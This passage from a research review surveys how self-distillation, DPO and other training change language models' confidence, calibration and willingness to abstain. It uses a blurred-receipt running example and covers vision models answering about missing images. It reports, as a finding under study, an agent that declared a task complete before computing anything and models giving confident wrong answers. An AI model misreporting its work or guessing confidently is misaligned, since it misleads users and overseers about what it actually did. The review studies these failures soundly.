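| An answer written earlier with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution, including its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

Uncertainty words fell by 95%, but much of that drop came from the answers becoming shorter. Per 1,000 tokens, they fell by two thirds. The confident tone was also justified, because the model with the solution was nearly always correct. That tone becomes a problem when a model without the solution learns to use it.

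To test this, the researchers trained the model on 800 correct answers it had written with the solution in view, and separately on 800 correct answers it had written without seeing the solution. Each figure is the percentage of competition or textbook mathematics problems that the model answered correctly.

| Training answers | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
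| Written without the solution | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| Written with the solution in view | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

Every training answer was correct, so filtering out mistakes would not have prevented the damage. But the two sets differed in length (about 12,000 tokens versus 2,000) as well as tone. A model trained on short answers learns to stop sooner, so this comparison can't separate the effect of expressing less doubt from the effect of doing less work.

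Kim and colleagues also ran the on-policy version and compared it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct final answers. GRPO raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 54.7% to 56.0%. Self-distillation with the full solution cut the score by about 40% in relative terms, and the drop was smaller when the solution left out the reasoning. Qwen3-8B lost 12% in its thinking mode, where it reasons at length before answering, and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B lost 46%. GPT-5.4 counted 21 expressions of doubt of any kind per answer before training, 24 after GRPO and 9 after self-distillation.

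One of their examples shows the change. The problem is to count the ways to fill a grid of six digits so that the rows and columns add up to given totals. The self-distilled model worked out that the digits in each column must sum to 9, multiplied 10 × 10 × 10, and concluded that all 1,000 arrangements were valid, missing a further constraint on the top row. The GRPO model kept checking its work, found the constraint, and gave the correct answer, 45.

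Besides changing the model's word choice, the training lowered the average entropy of its next-word probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, from 0.378 to 0.248 while accuracy fell. This drop is closer to evidence of overconfidence than a count of "maybe" is. In Qwen3-8B with thinking switched off, entropy was already low and stayed at about 0.1.

Asking the teacher to express as much uncertainty as possible had little effect. When given the solution, the teacher used 31 uncertainty words instead of 9, compared with 183 without the solution. The student still got much worse.

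### Does removing doubt cause the loss?

Kim and colleagues tested this by penalising the ten words directly. GRPO gives each word a positive or negative weight based on how the whole answer scored against others. The researchers capped the weight at −0.5 wherever one of the ten words appeared, even in correct answers. The model's answers became shorter and less accurate, though accuracy fell less than under self-distillation. Suppressing the words can therefore reduce accuracy, but the test doesn't show that it causes most of the loss under self-distillation.

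In a companion paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain why the words might matter. They cut failed attempts short, inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?", and let the model continue. This rescued about 15% of the failures, even though the phrase didn't indicate where the mistake was. Without the phrase, restarting near the end of an attempt rescued almost none.

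In a test of four reasoning models, when the models expressed doubt without a visible error, the reasoning they doubted was wrong only 24% of the time. Such doubts are still useful because rechecking a correct step takes little work. But they would be a poor basis for abstention, because a model that gave up whenever it wrote "wait" would mostly abandon sound reasoning.

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) changed only what the teacher was given, which makes the comparison cleaner. All the students below are Qwen3-1.7B, tested on three competition exams.

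| Teacher | Average accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, with only the problem | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, with the solution | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, with the solution | 30.8% |

The larger teacher helped only when it didn't have the solution. Kaur and colleagues found losses of 0.8 to 6.4 points in all five thinking models they tried. In one attempt that reached the right answer, the teacher with the solution gave the word "but", at the start of a self-correction, about 1/300,000 of the probability the student gave it. Training with the larger teacher reduced the frequency of "wait" from 3.85 to 2.54 per 1,000 tokens when the teacher had the solution, but only to 3.79 when it didn't.

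But hedging words fell only from 3.79 to 3.62 per 1,000 tokens across the five self-distilled models, and that drop seems too small to explain the losses by itself. The researchers say they haven't established the cause.

Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, found evidence against the simple explanation. The informed teacher discouraged words of reconsideration in both short direct answers and long reasoning, yet accuracy rose after training on the short answers and fell after training on the long reasoning. Removing or reducing the loss at those words didn't improve accuracy, and the model used them about as often as before. But they ran this test on short answers, where training was already helping, so it doesn't show whether the same change would prevent the drop in accuracy with long reasoning.

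### When the same training helps

Self-distillation has also worked well. In chemistry it raised scores faster than GRPO and made answers much shorter, and its developers reported similar gains in other sciences, tool use and programming. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the tasks are. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six types, and its training and test questions come from the same pool. The programming set has 131 problems, used for both training and testing. In mathematics, they trained the model on about 14,000 different problems and tested it on types it hadn't practised.

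They tested this by training Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores with answers up to eight times shorter. At 512, the shorter answers began to hurt even the training score. On unfamiliar tests, scores fell most for the models trained on the fewest problems, and even the model trained on the full set scored lower than before training. This fits the explanation that new kinds of problems need more checking than practised ones.

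A narrow receipt test could mislead in the same way. If training and testing both used receipts from the café where most bills come to 4.50, a model that guessed 4.50 instead of answering "I cannot read it" would look more accurate. Its wrong guesses would show up when someone photographed an unreadable receipt from another shop.

Some of the reported gains may not come from the extra information. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a teacher that had thinking switched on and a student that answered directly. On problems like those in training, the student gained 1.8 points without any solution, 3.1 with a polished solution, and 1.7 with the answer to a different problem. In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), Shrestha and Tessier found no consistent benefit from the correct solution across models and datasets.

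Qiu and Agarwal found that teachers without the solution often did as well as teachers with it, or better. When the students answered directly, those trained by an uninformed thinking teacher beat those trained by an informed one by 15 points for Qwen3-4B and 9 for Qwen3-8B. Having the solution raised Qwen3-8B's own accuracy on hard problems from 0% to 59%. But when informed teachers of three sizes were asked whether a partial attempt was correct so far, they flagged only 13–26% of the attempts that contained an error. A teacher that can solve a problem may therefore still give poor guidance on when to doubt an attempt.

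### Which extra information does harm?

In their review of the field in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) propose that a teacher's extra information is safe if the student could reconstruct it from what it will have when deployed, and harmful if the student has to assume or memorise it. They take the idea from robotics. A driving system with only a camera can learn from one that knows the exact position of every car, because the cars are visible in the image. When the teacher acts on something the student can't observe, imitation can produce bad policies however long the student trains.

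Under this test, a developer can reasonably train a model to answer "48.20" for a slightly blurred receipt that a careful reader could make out, but not for a black photograph. For images between these two, the right target depends on how legible the total is, which the developer would have to measure for each image.

The evidence is less consistent on which kinds of information are riskiest. Robert and Qader rank the bare final answer as the riskiest, followed by worked solutions, with plans, hints and error messages safer. They cite *DOPD* (2026), in which a small model learned from a larger one and scored 59.5 when the teacher had the final answer, 63.0 when it had nothing extra and 71.3 when it had step-by-step hints. But in Kaur and colleagues' self-distillation runs, the bare answer did less harm than the full solution. Robert and Qader acknowledge that the evidence only partly supports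 their ranking. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), OLMo-3-7B-Think got worse whether its teacher had the solution, the answer, or the solution to an unrelated problem, so information about the answer can't be the only cause of that model's decline.

The behaviour closest to a confident guess appears in agents, which act through software over several turns. Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, gave the teacher a short instruction on how to complete each task. For one task, the instruction was to look up a user's music recommendations, count the artists and submit the most frequent one. The student, tested without an instruction, followed the same two-step pattern but looked up playlists instead. It declared the task complete before computing anything, then submitted a variable it had never set. This matches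 the receipt derivation, since the student learned the parts of the reply that stay the same across tasks but not the parts that depended on the instruction.

On AppWorld, a test of agents that use everyday apps, self-distillation cut Gemma4-E4B's average score from 13.0 to 0.6, while GRPO raised it to 27.2. Su and colleagues then put the same kind of instruction in the agent's own prompt when it mostly failed a task, let it try again, and trained it with the instruction still there. The score rose to 32.5, even though the agent had no instructions at test time. This method never trains the model to match a reply that depends on information missing from its prompt. The equivalent for receipts would be to train on "48.20" only when the sharp photograph is in the input.

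*Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) found that student models in mathematics can also pick up references to evidence they don't have, writing phrases such as "the given solution" in exams where they had received only the questions. The image equivalent would be a reply that describes a photograph the model never received, and vision-language models can show a higher mirage rate after fine-tuning on valid images alone. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) notes that when developers apply self-distillation to such models, the teacher's extra information is often visual.

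### From doubtful words to abstention

None of these reasoning experiments measured abstention. They scored final answers as right or wrong, so "I can't solve this" received no credit. They also counted uncertainty words throughout the reasoning, most of which come before the model settles on an answer. A model can write "maybe" repeatedly in its reasoning and still make a confident guess by giving the user a wrong answer, such as "1000", without any caveat. A model could also use few uncertainty words in its reasoning and then abstain.

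A well-posed math problem also contains everything needed to solve it, so a model that keeps rechecking its work may reach the answer. But rechecking can't recover digits that blur has destroyed in a photograph. The fall in AIME scores therefore can't predict how much abstention on receipts would fall. The copying of a confident manner is more likely to carry over, since it needs no evidence from the input.

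Preference pairs also train different words than distillation does. Suppose the preferred reply to a blurred receipt is "The total is 48.20" and the rejected one is "The total is 43.20". The shared opening cancels in the DPO loss, so the pair has no direct effect on whether the model answers or abstains. Distillation affects that choice because it trains the opening too. DPO does so only when the two replies open differently, such as when the rejected one is "I cannot read it".

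## What does ordinary preference training do to abstention and confidence?

Ordinary preference data, with no degraded inputs, also contains pairs in which one reply answers and the other abstains, or one is firm and the other hedged. Training on those pairs changes how readily a model answers, in the direction the labels favour. So if a model abstains less on blurred receipts after training on response contrasts, the degraded inputs may not be the cause. A fair test would compare it with a copy given the same amount of DPO on ordinary pairs.

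### Do raters prefer confident answers?

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported that human raters disliked expressed uncertainty, and Leng and colleagues found a similar bias in reward models, which learn to predict raters' choices. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found the same bias in five reward models, most of them close to the best available. They took questions with known answers and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some of the replies. A sensible reward model $r$ would rank the replies in this order:

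$$r(\text{right})\ge r(\text{right, hedged})\ge r(\text{wrong, hedged})\ge r(\text{wrong})$$

All five models preferred the plain wrong answer to the hedged wrong one. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

The bias was easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues measured the average difference between a reward model's internal activations for hedged and direct replies, then removed that component. Each model then favored direct answers on questions where it could already distinguish correct from incorrect answers, and hedged answers where it couldn't. So the models had some usable information about their own reliability, but a general preference for directness had outweighed it.

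AI judges of image descriptions can instead prefer hedged replies. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) added hedges to 96 replies to MMHalBench questions without changing their claims. They changed phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be" and added openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image". Three AI judges then gave the replies average scores 0.17 to 0.20 points higher, and the share they marked as hallucinated fell by 1 to 3 percentage points. In preference data labelled by AI judges, the preferred replies contained about 1.5 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. After DPO on that data, LLaVA-1.5-7B hedged 2.3 times as often.

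The experiment changed the hedges and the openings together, so it can't show which raised the scores. The effect is far too small to explain mDPO's 16-point fall in hallucinations on the same benchmark, but it is a reason to distrust small gains measured by an AI judge. Both findings may be right, because "appears to be" sounds like careful description, while "I'm not entirely sure" sounds like ignorance.

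Neither phrase is an abstention, since an answer follows. The evidence for a bias is weaker for refusals. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that whether a reply was a refusal did little to distinguish chosen from rejected replies in human preference data. Preference models can also favour replies that avoid the issue. In an example from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), most people preferred a reply with specific technical details, but the model preferred one that listed vague generalities.

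Whatever raters prefer, hedges are useful to people when they are in the right place. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested people working with an AI partner. When the researchers added hedges to exactly the AI's wrong answers, people accepted 34% of those answers instead of 59%, and still accepted most of the correct ones. When the hedges followed the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty, some landed on correct answers, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%. (The differences in this second version were not statistically significant.)

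Models' unprompted hedges are closer to the second case. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so a hedge is only a weak sign that an answer is wrong.

### Abstention at each stage of training

The Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3 at every stage of its training, which few developers do. Training starts from a Llama 3.1 base model that has only learned to predict text. The model then goes through supervised tuning on example answers, DPO, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model for answers that a program can check.

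*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested every stage on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions in total. Its main measure is abstention recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. It also measured accuracy on the answerable questions.

| Stage | Recall, 8B model | Accuracy, 8B | Recall, 70B model | Accuracy, 70B |
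|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| Supervised tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| DPO | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| Verifiable rewards | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

DPO raised abstention recall by ten points in both model sizes, and accuracy by nine. This is evidence against the idea that preference training simply rewards confident answers. Some of the gain may come from hedging, because Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply as an abstention if it expresses enough uncertainty or adds caveats. Their judge model also agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. The gain probably doesn't come from abstaining on everything, because the tested models rarely abstained on questions they should have answered.

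The last stage lowered recall by a point or two. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding definite answers leads models to give them even when a question has none. They found much larger drops when they compared reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill had a recall of 46%, against 66% for Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 had 43%, against 71% for Qwen2.5 32B. The reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. These models date from early 2025, and the comparison covers all the training that turned them into reasoning models, so it is weak evidence about the effect of verifiable rewards in particular.

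Questions whose context lacked a detail needed for the answer went against the trend. Tülu 3's training made the 8B model worse at abstaining on them, with a sharp drop during supervised tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of these questions by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. A problem might then read only "How much does she pay in total?", with no prices or quantities. These questions are the closest in the benchmark to a blurred receipt. They can look normal, whereas the wording often shows that something is wrong in the other kinds, which include questions nobody can answer, questions with a false premise, and questions of opinion.

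The researchers attribute this to the small number of such prompts in the training data. That seems plausible, and it resembles the copying described in the previous section. If the example answers all respond to questions that contain the necessary information, the model learns to produce complete answers and gets no practice at noticing when something is missing. Other models behave as if they had learned the same thing. In *Wrong with Confidence*, only 27 of 471 attempted answers to underspecified prompts mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption first.

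### Sharper probabilities, better scores

Abstention recall doesn't measure whether a model's confidence is accurate. Moon compared confidence with accuracy for Tülu 3 8B and three other open recipes, using 500 multiple-choice questions. Confidence is the probability the model gives to the option it chooses, and overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy. From supervised tuning to preference optimization (DPO or a closely related method), overconfidence rose by 0.093 on average, while accuracy fell by only 0.005.

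Most of this rise was sharpening. A model turns raw scores $z_i$ for the options into probabilities with

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the temperature $T$ is normally 1. Suppose a model should give 80% to one of two options, odds of 4 to 1. If training doubles all the gaps between raw scores, the odds become 16 to 1 and the probability 94%. Setting $T=2$ brings it back to 80%. Moon fitted one temperature to each model. The fitted values rose in all four recipes, but after the correction, calibration error (the typical gap between confidence and accuracy) was within 0.015 of its earlier value. How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones hardly changed either. In the terms of selective classification, preference optimization left the risk-coverage curve about where it was.

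Moon also asked the models 1,000 short factual questions with a stated threshold of 0.75, or a penalty of 3 points per error. Each cell gives the values before and after preference optimization.

| Recipe | Overconfidence, multiple choice | Fitted temperature | Abstention, short questions | Points per short question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.184 → 0.262 | 2.19 → 3.57 | 48% → 70% | −0.79 → −0.28 |
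| OLMo 2 7B | 0.103 → 0.238 | 1.49 → 2.66 | 3% → 3% | −0.92 → −0.80 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.189 → 0.252 | 2.13 → 3.12 | 5% → 6% | −0.58 → −0.42 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.160 → 0.254 | 1.95 → 3.14 | 7% → 12% | −1.08 → −0.94 |

After preference training, all four models were more overconfident, but they also scored better. OLMo 3 improved by abstaining more often. Its figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 33 to 15 per 100 questions, while correct answers fell only from 19 to 16. Tülu 3 abstained about as often as before but answered more questions correctly, with wrong answers falling from about 38 to 34 per 100 and correct answers rising from 57 to 60. All four models still scored below zero, the score a model would get by always abstaining.

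The recipes are not independent, since Moon traces their preference data to two sources. Tülu 3's overconfidence figure is also uncertain, because on about three quarters of the multiple-choice questions, at least one of its two versions put less than half of its probability on the four option letters. On the remaining questions, though, overconfidence rises by almost the same amount.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, describe a similar change in more alarming terms. They put 22,267 factual questions to Tülu 3 8B at each stage and counted the answers with an average word probability of at least 95%. The last column is calculated from the other two.

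| Stage | Very confident and correct | Very confident and wrong | Share of very confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| Supervised tuning | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| Verifiable rewards | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

Between the first stage and the last, very confident errors became almost 14 times as common and very confident correct answers nearly four times as common. Sharpening could produce both changes. As probabilities rise, answers that were less certain cross the 95% threshold, and those are wrong more often.

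Sharpening also weakens the popular check of asking a model the same question several times and distrusting answers that vary. Huang and colleagues found that 68% of very confident errors stayed the same across ten more samples. A measure of this variation separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.78 in base models and 0.51, about chance, in finished models.

Huang and colleagues trace the problem to the DPO loss, which always falls a little further as the gap between the two replies widens, so training never has a reason to stop. They put a ceiling on the gap:

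$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\min(\beta\,g(x,y_w)-\beta\,g(x,y_l),\,M)\big)$$

Once a pair reaches the ceiling $M$, it no longer affects training. The ceiling is lower on inputs where the reference model was less certain. After one pass through the data, the ceiling removed only 2.4% of the very confident errors in one Mistral-7B model. After eight passes, ordinary DPO had produced 2,409 such errors and DPO with the ceiling had produced 1,559, with accuracies of 43.8% and 47.6% respectively. The runaway growth is therefore mostly a risk of long training.

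### Current frontier models

The models in these stage comparisons are small, and the best current ones do much better on factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% of questions answered correctly and a score of 67. This implies that it got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, it would still score about 43.

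Another measure on the same page is the share of wrong answers among replies that weren't correct. For Fable 5.2 it works out to about 57%, so when the model doesn't give the right answer, it answers wrongly more often than it abstains. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, is next at 8%, so a low rate doesn't require much knowledge. Willingness to abstain seems to depend a good deal on how developers train a model. Without checkpoints from each training stage, outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from preference training.

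These results also don't show how the same models treat degraded inputs, such as a blurred receipt. Jackson and colleagues designed the questions to be independent of context and tools, so a model has to judge what it remembers rather than whether its input is complete.

### Is overconfidence the same problem as failing to abstain?

Three of the studies above tested Tülu 3 8B. During DPO, its abstention recall rose by ten points, its overconfidence rose by about 0.06, and its very confident errors more than doubled. Preference training can evidently make a model more willing to say that a question has no answer while making its probabilities less accurate on questions that have one.

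The remedies differ too. A temperature correction can repair the probabilities, but it doesn't change which word is most likely, so a model that always writes its most likely next word, as Moon's did, will give the same answers and abstentions at any temperature. By contrast, Kirichenko and colleagues raised abstention without changing the model's weights, using a system prompt that described when not to answer.

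The two problems combine when software uses the model's confidence to decide whether to show an answer. Suppose it shows a total only if the probability is above 75%. A reading with a 65% chance of being right should stay hidden, but if training has doubled the gaps between raw scores, the model's probability for it rises to 78% and the user sees the total. The right temperature would bring the probability back to 65%, but a temperature fitted on sharp receipts might not work for blurred ones.

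## Does it work to prefer abstention on degraded inputs?

Of the four designs, only an abstention pair can make "I cannot read it" the preferred reply. A model trained on enough of these pairs will almost certainly abstain more on blurred receipts. It is harder to predict how blurred a receipt must be before the model abstains, and how many readable receipts it will also decline.

### What threshold do the labels set?

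Suppose a model reads many receipts and we build one pair from each reading. If the total is right, the pair prefers it to "I cannot read it". If the total is wrong, the pair prefers the abstention. Take a group of receipts that the model can't tell apart, and let $p$ be the share it reads correctly. Training shifts the log-odds of answering over abstaining by

$$h=g(x,\text{answer})-g(x,\text{abstention})$$

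and the average DPO loss for the group is

$$-p\log\sigma(\beta h)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta h)$$

This is the logarithmic score for a stated probability of $\sigma(\beta h)$. That score is proper, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta h)=p$. Solving for the odds gives

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{answer})}{\pi_\theta(\text{abstention})}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{answer})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{abstention})}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

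If the starting model is equally likely to answer or abstain, the trained model favours answering whenever $p$ is above one half. When several totals are possible, the formula applies to each one separately, with $p$ as its chance of being right.

With $\beta=0.1$ the exponent is 10, so the threshold is very sharp. The odds of answering are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, at $p=0.6$ and about 1 to 58 at $p=0.4$. A model trained to this optimum would answer 98% of the time on receipts that it misreads 40% of the time, so how often it answers is a poor measure of its confidence.

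The starting odds change the threshold only modestly, because the exponent doesn't apply to them. Suppose the starting model is 1,000 times likelier to answer than to abstain. At $p=1/3$ the last factor is $(1/2)^{10}$, about 1/1,000, which cancels those odds, so the threshold drops from one half to about one third.

A threshold of one half suits a penalty of 1 point per error. To raise it, a developer can count every pair in which the answer was wrong $w$ times. The ratio in the formula becomes $p/\big(w(1-p)\big)$ and the threshold moves to

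$$t=\frac{w}{1+w}$$

A weight of 3 gives a threshold of 0.75, so $w$ plays the same role as the error penalty in Chow's rule. The odds would then be about 18 to 1 in favor of answering at $p=0.8$ and about 12 to 1 against at $p=0.7$.

If abstention always loses, $p$ is in effect 1, however often the model misreads the receipts. The loss keeps falling as the odds of answering grow, and no threshold exists. If a developer instead marks "I cannot read it" as the better reply to every blurred receipt, including those the model reads correctly 80% of the time, the model learns to abstain on all of them.

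Many datasets choose the label by the kind of input, without checking whether the model's answer was right. In that case, $p$ is the share of pairs that prefer an answer within a group of inputs the model can't tell apart. Adding more unanswerable examples to the group lowers this share and makes the model more cautious, whether or not the developer intended it. Supervised training on target replies works similarly, but without the exponent or the reference model. At its optimum, the model abstains on each group exactly as often as the targets do.

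### Answers about images that aren't there

Asadi and colleagues introduced the term "mirage" in *MIRAGE* (2026) for a form of confident guessing in which a model treats a missing or unrelated image as the evidence for its answer. This differs from an ordinary hallucination, in which the model adds false details to an image it did receive. Ahmed and colleagues, who build on *MIRAGE*, report its finding that at least one frontier model correctly answered three quarters of the questions in three benchmarks without the image.

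Such counts are hard to interpret without a comparison with guessing. Ahmed and colleagues gave five models 4,751 questions without the images, and at least one model answered correctly on 46% of them. The figure was 61% on multiple-choice questions, but five models guessing at random would have reached 70% by the same measure. On open questions, where a guess is rarely correct, it was 17.5%.

Their explanation of mirages starts from the loss in ordinary supervised training. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer. The lowest loss that a model can reach with the image is the entropy $H(A\mid Q,V)$, and the lowest it can reach while ignoring the image is $H(A\mid Q)$. The difference is the conditional mutual information,

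$$I(A;V\mid Q)=H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V)$$

which measures how much the image reveals about the answer once the question is known. At the café where 80% of receipts are for 4.50, suppose four other totals share the remaining 20% equally. A model that never looked at a photograph would lose only 0.78 per receipt compared with a perfect reader. If 1,000 totals were equally likely, it would lose 6.9. Training therefore gives a model little reason to look when the answer is easy to guess.

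The loss also never evaluates the model on a blank or mismatched image, so it doesn't determine how the model replies to one. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model then averages its answers over the images that might accompany the question, giving more weight to likelier ones, and so in effect answers about a typical image for that question. This is an assumption, but it fits Asadi and colleagues' observation that mirages lean towards alarming findings, since images often enter datasets because they show something noteworthy.

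### Why the contrast was not enough

The first remedy that Ahmed and colleagues propose is an input contrast with several wrong images at once. It scores each image $v_k$ by how much likelier it makes the correct answer $a$ to the question $q$ than a blank image, $\varnothing$, does. It then rewards the model for scoring the right image, $v_0$, above the others:

$$-\log\frac{p_\theta(a\mid q,v_0)\,/\,p_\theta(a\mid q,\varnothing)}{\sum_k p_\theta(a\mid q,v_k)\,/\,p_\theta(a\mid q,\varnothing)}$$

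A model that ignores the image gives all $K$ images the same score, so its contrastive loss is always $\log K$, or 1.61 for five images. Ahmed and colleagues prove that no such model can minimise the ordinary and contrastive losses together if the images carry some information about the answers.

But $p_\theta(a\mid q,\varnothing)$ divides every term, so it cancels, and the contrast does not directly train the reply to a blank image. For the wrong images, the contrast makes the correct answer less likely without specifying a replacement, as with the input contrasts discussed earlier. When the researchers trained one model with this loss, its mirage rate stayed near the starting level.

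The paper's main method uses a different contrast, which the proof doesn't cover. It compares the model's internal representations of questions and images, without using any answers. Used alone, this contrast raised the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, from 45.0% to 72.6%.

### Four images for every question

The full method, TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence), adds a second stage that trains abstention directly, using supervised learning on target replies rather than preference pairs. Each of 3,000 questions appears with four images: the right one, a black one, a wrong one from the same field and a wrong one from another field. The ten fields include chest X-rays, documents and video frames. For the right image, the target is the correct answer. For the black image, it's a statement that the image is blank. For the two wrong images, it's a statement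 that the image doesn't show what the question asks about.

Ahmed and colleagues then tested ten models, some trained several times, on 1,000 new questions with four images each. Across 15 training runs, mirage rates on the blank and wrong images fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. Training also lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate on MMStar, a separate benchmark, from 38.0% to 5.2%.

These rates come from a judge model, GPT-5.5, which read each reply along with a short description of the image. It counted a reply as a mirage unless the reply pointed out the problem or described the unrelated image correctly. Checked against people's labels for 420 of the replies, the judge caught 96% of the mirages, but only 60% of the replies it marked as mirages were mirages. For a second judge, which Asadi and colleagues designed to read only the reply, that figure was 48%. The true rates are therefore probably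 lower than those published. By people's labels, training still lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 39% to 12%, a slightly smaller improvement than the main judge's drop from 45% to 14%.

Training helped least on wrong images from the same field. Over four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average mirage rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on blank images and from 23.7% to 3.5% on images from another field, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on wrong images from the same field. The model also abstained more often on the right images, with the rate rising from 2.6% to 14.8%.

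The supervised optimum suggests why the last two problems occur together. A right X-ray and a wrong one can look much alike, and for each question the training data contain one example of each. If the model can't tell them apart, half its targets are answers and half are abstentions, so any policy will produce mirages, false abstentions or both. People found these cases hard too. The two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 replies to same-field images, compared with 13 of 140 for blank ones. (A receipt from another shop would be a poor test of "What is the total?", because the question fits any receipt. The question has to mention something that only the right image shows.)

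### Which examples teach abstention?

Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different subsets of the four images, using only the second stage, to find out which images mattered. All figures are percentages. The last column is the share of right images on which the model abstained.

| Training examples | Mirage rate, overall | Blank | Same field | Other field | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
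| None (starting model) | 44.7 | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
| Right images only | 96.4 | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| Right and blank | 61.1 | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
| Right and both wrong kinds | 12.8 | 21.8 | 15.0 | 1.6 | 26.4 |
| All four | 6.1 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 77.3 | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 0.4 |

Training on right images alone more than doubled the mirage rate, even though every target was a correct answer to a readable image. Part of the reason may be that the targets were very short, and a reply of just "48.20" leaves little room to mention that the photograph is black. Instructing the starting model to answer directly raised its rate from 44.7% to 89.9%. After TIDE training, the same instruction raised the rate only from 13.9% to 15.6%.

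The last row is the most informative for anyone who hopes to add a few refusals to a dataset. Its training examples used the same refusal sentence, but paired it with unanswerable questions about the correct image. The model still produced mirages 77.3% of the time, and between 77% and 81% when the researchers repeated the experiment. With LRV-Instruction, an existing dataset that teaches models to reject false claims about an image, the rate was 73.9%. A model can therefore learn to refuse flawed questions and still answer reasonable ones when the image is a black square. To learn to abstain in that case, it needs training examples in which the image is the problem.

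Abstention was also easy to undo. Reversing the two stages, so that the contrast came last, left Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate between 51% and 58%, above where it had started. The model still declined blank images but no longer declined wrong ones. Other models, including Gemma-3-12B, did as well or better with the reversed order.

The result closest to the receipt example comes from blurring the correct images. TIDE's training included no blurred images, yet abstention rose from 29% to 63% as the blur increased. With the second stage alone, it rose from 22% to 75%. This is encouraging because what the model learned from blank and wrong images carried over to blur. But these averages don't show whether the model declined the images that had become unreadable and answered the rest, and it already declined more than a fifth of the sharp ones.

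### Training with preference pairs

Preference methods have a less consistent record. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* compares four kinds of training on MoHoBench, a set of questions that can't be answered from their images. ORPO combines supervised learning on the preferred reply with a preference term, and SimPO is a preference method without a reference model. Each cell shows the share of 900 test questions that the model refused, followed in brackets by the share of replies that contained both a refusal and an attempt to answer.

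| Training | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% (2%) | 27% (2%) | 35% (2%) |
| Supervised | 88% (28%) | 90% (17%) | 95% (18%) |
| ORPO | 84% (33%) | 87% (13%) | 94% (22%) |
| DPO | 40% (2%) | 31% (1%) | 89% (24%) |
| SimPO | 20% (3%) | 28% (2%) | 39% (3%) |

The two methods that directly raise the probability of the refusal changed behaviour most. DPO and SimPO reward only a wider gap between the two replies, which can happen without the refusal becoming likely. That would explain most of the results in the table, but not why DPO worked so well on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

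The mixed replies are a drawback because someone filing expenses who reads "The photograph is too blurred to read, but the total is 43.20" may well copy the number despite the warning. One possible cause is that the model learns the opening words of a refusal and then continues as it would have before training. For the supervised InternVL3-2B, 28% of replies were mixed, so its rate of clean refusals could be as low as 60%.

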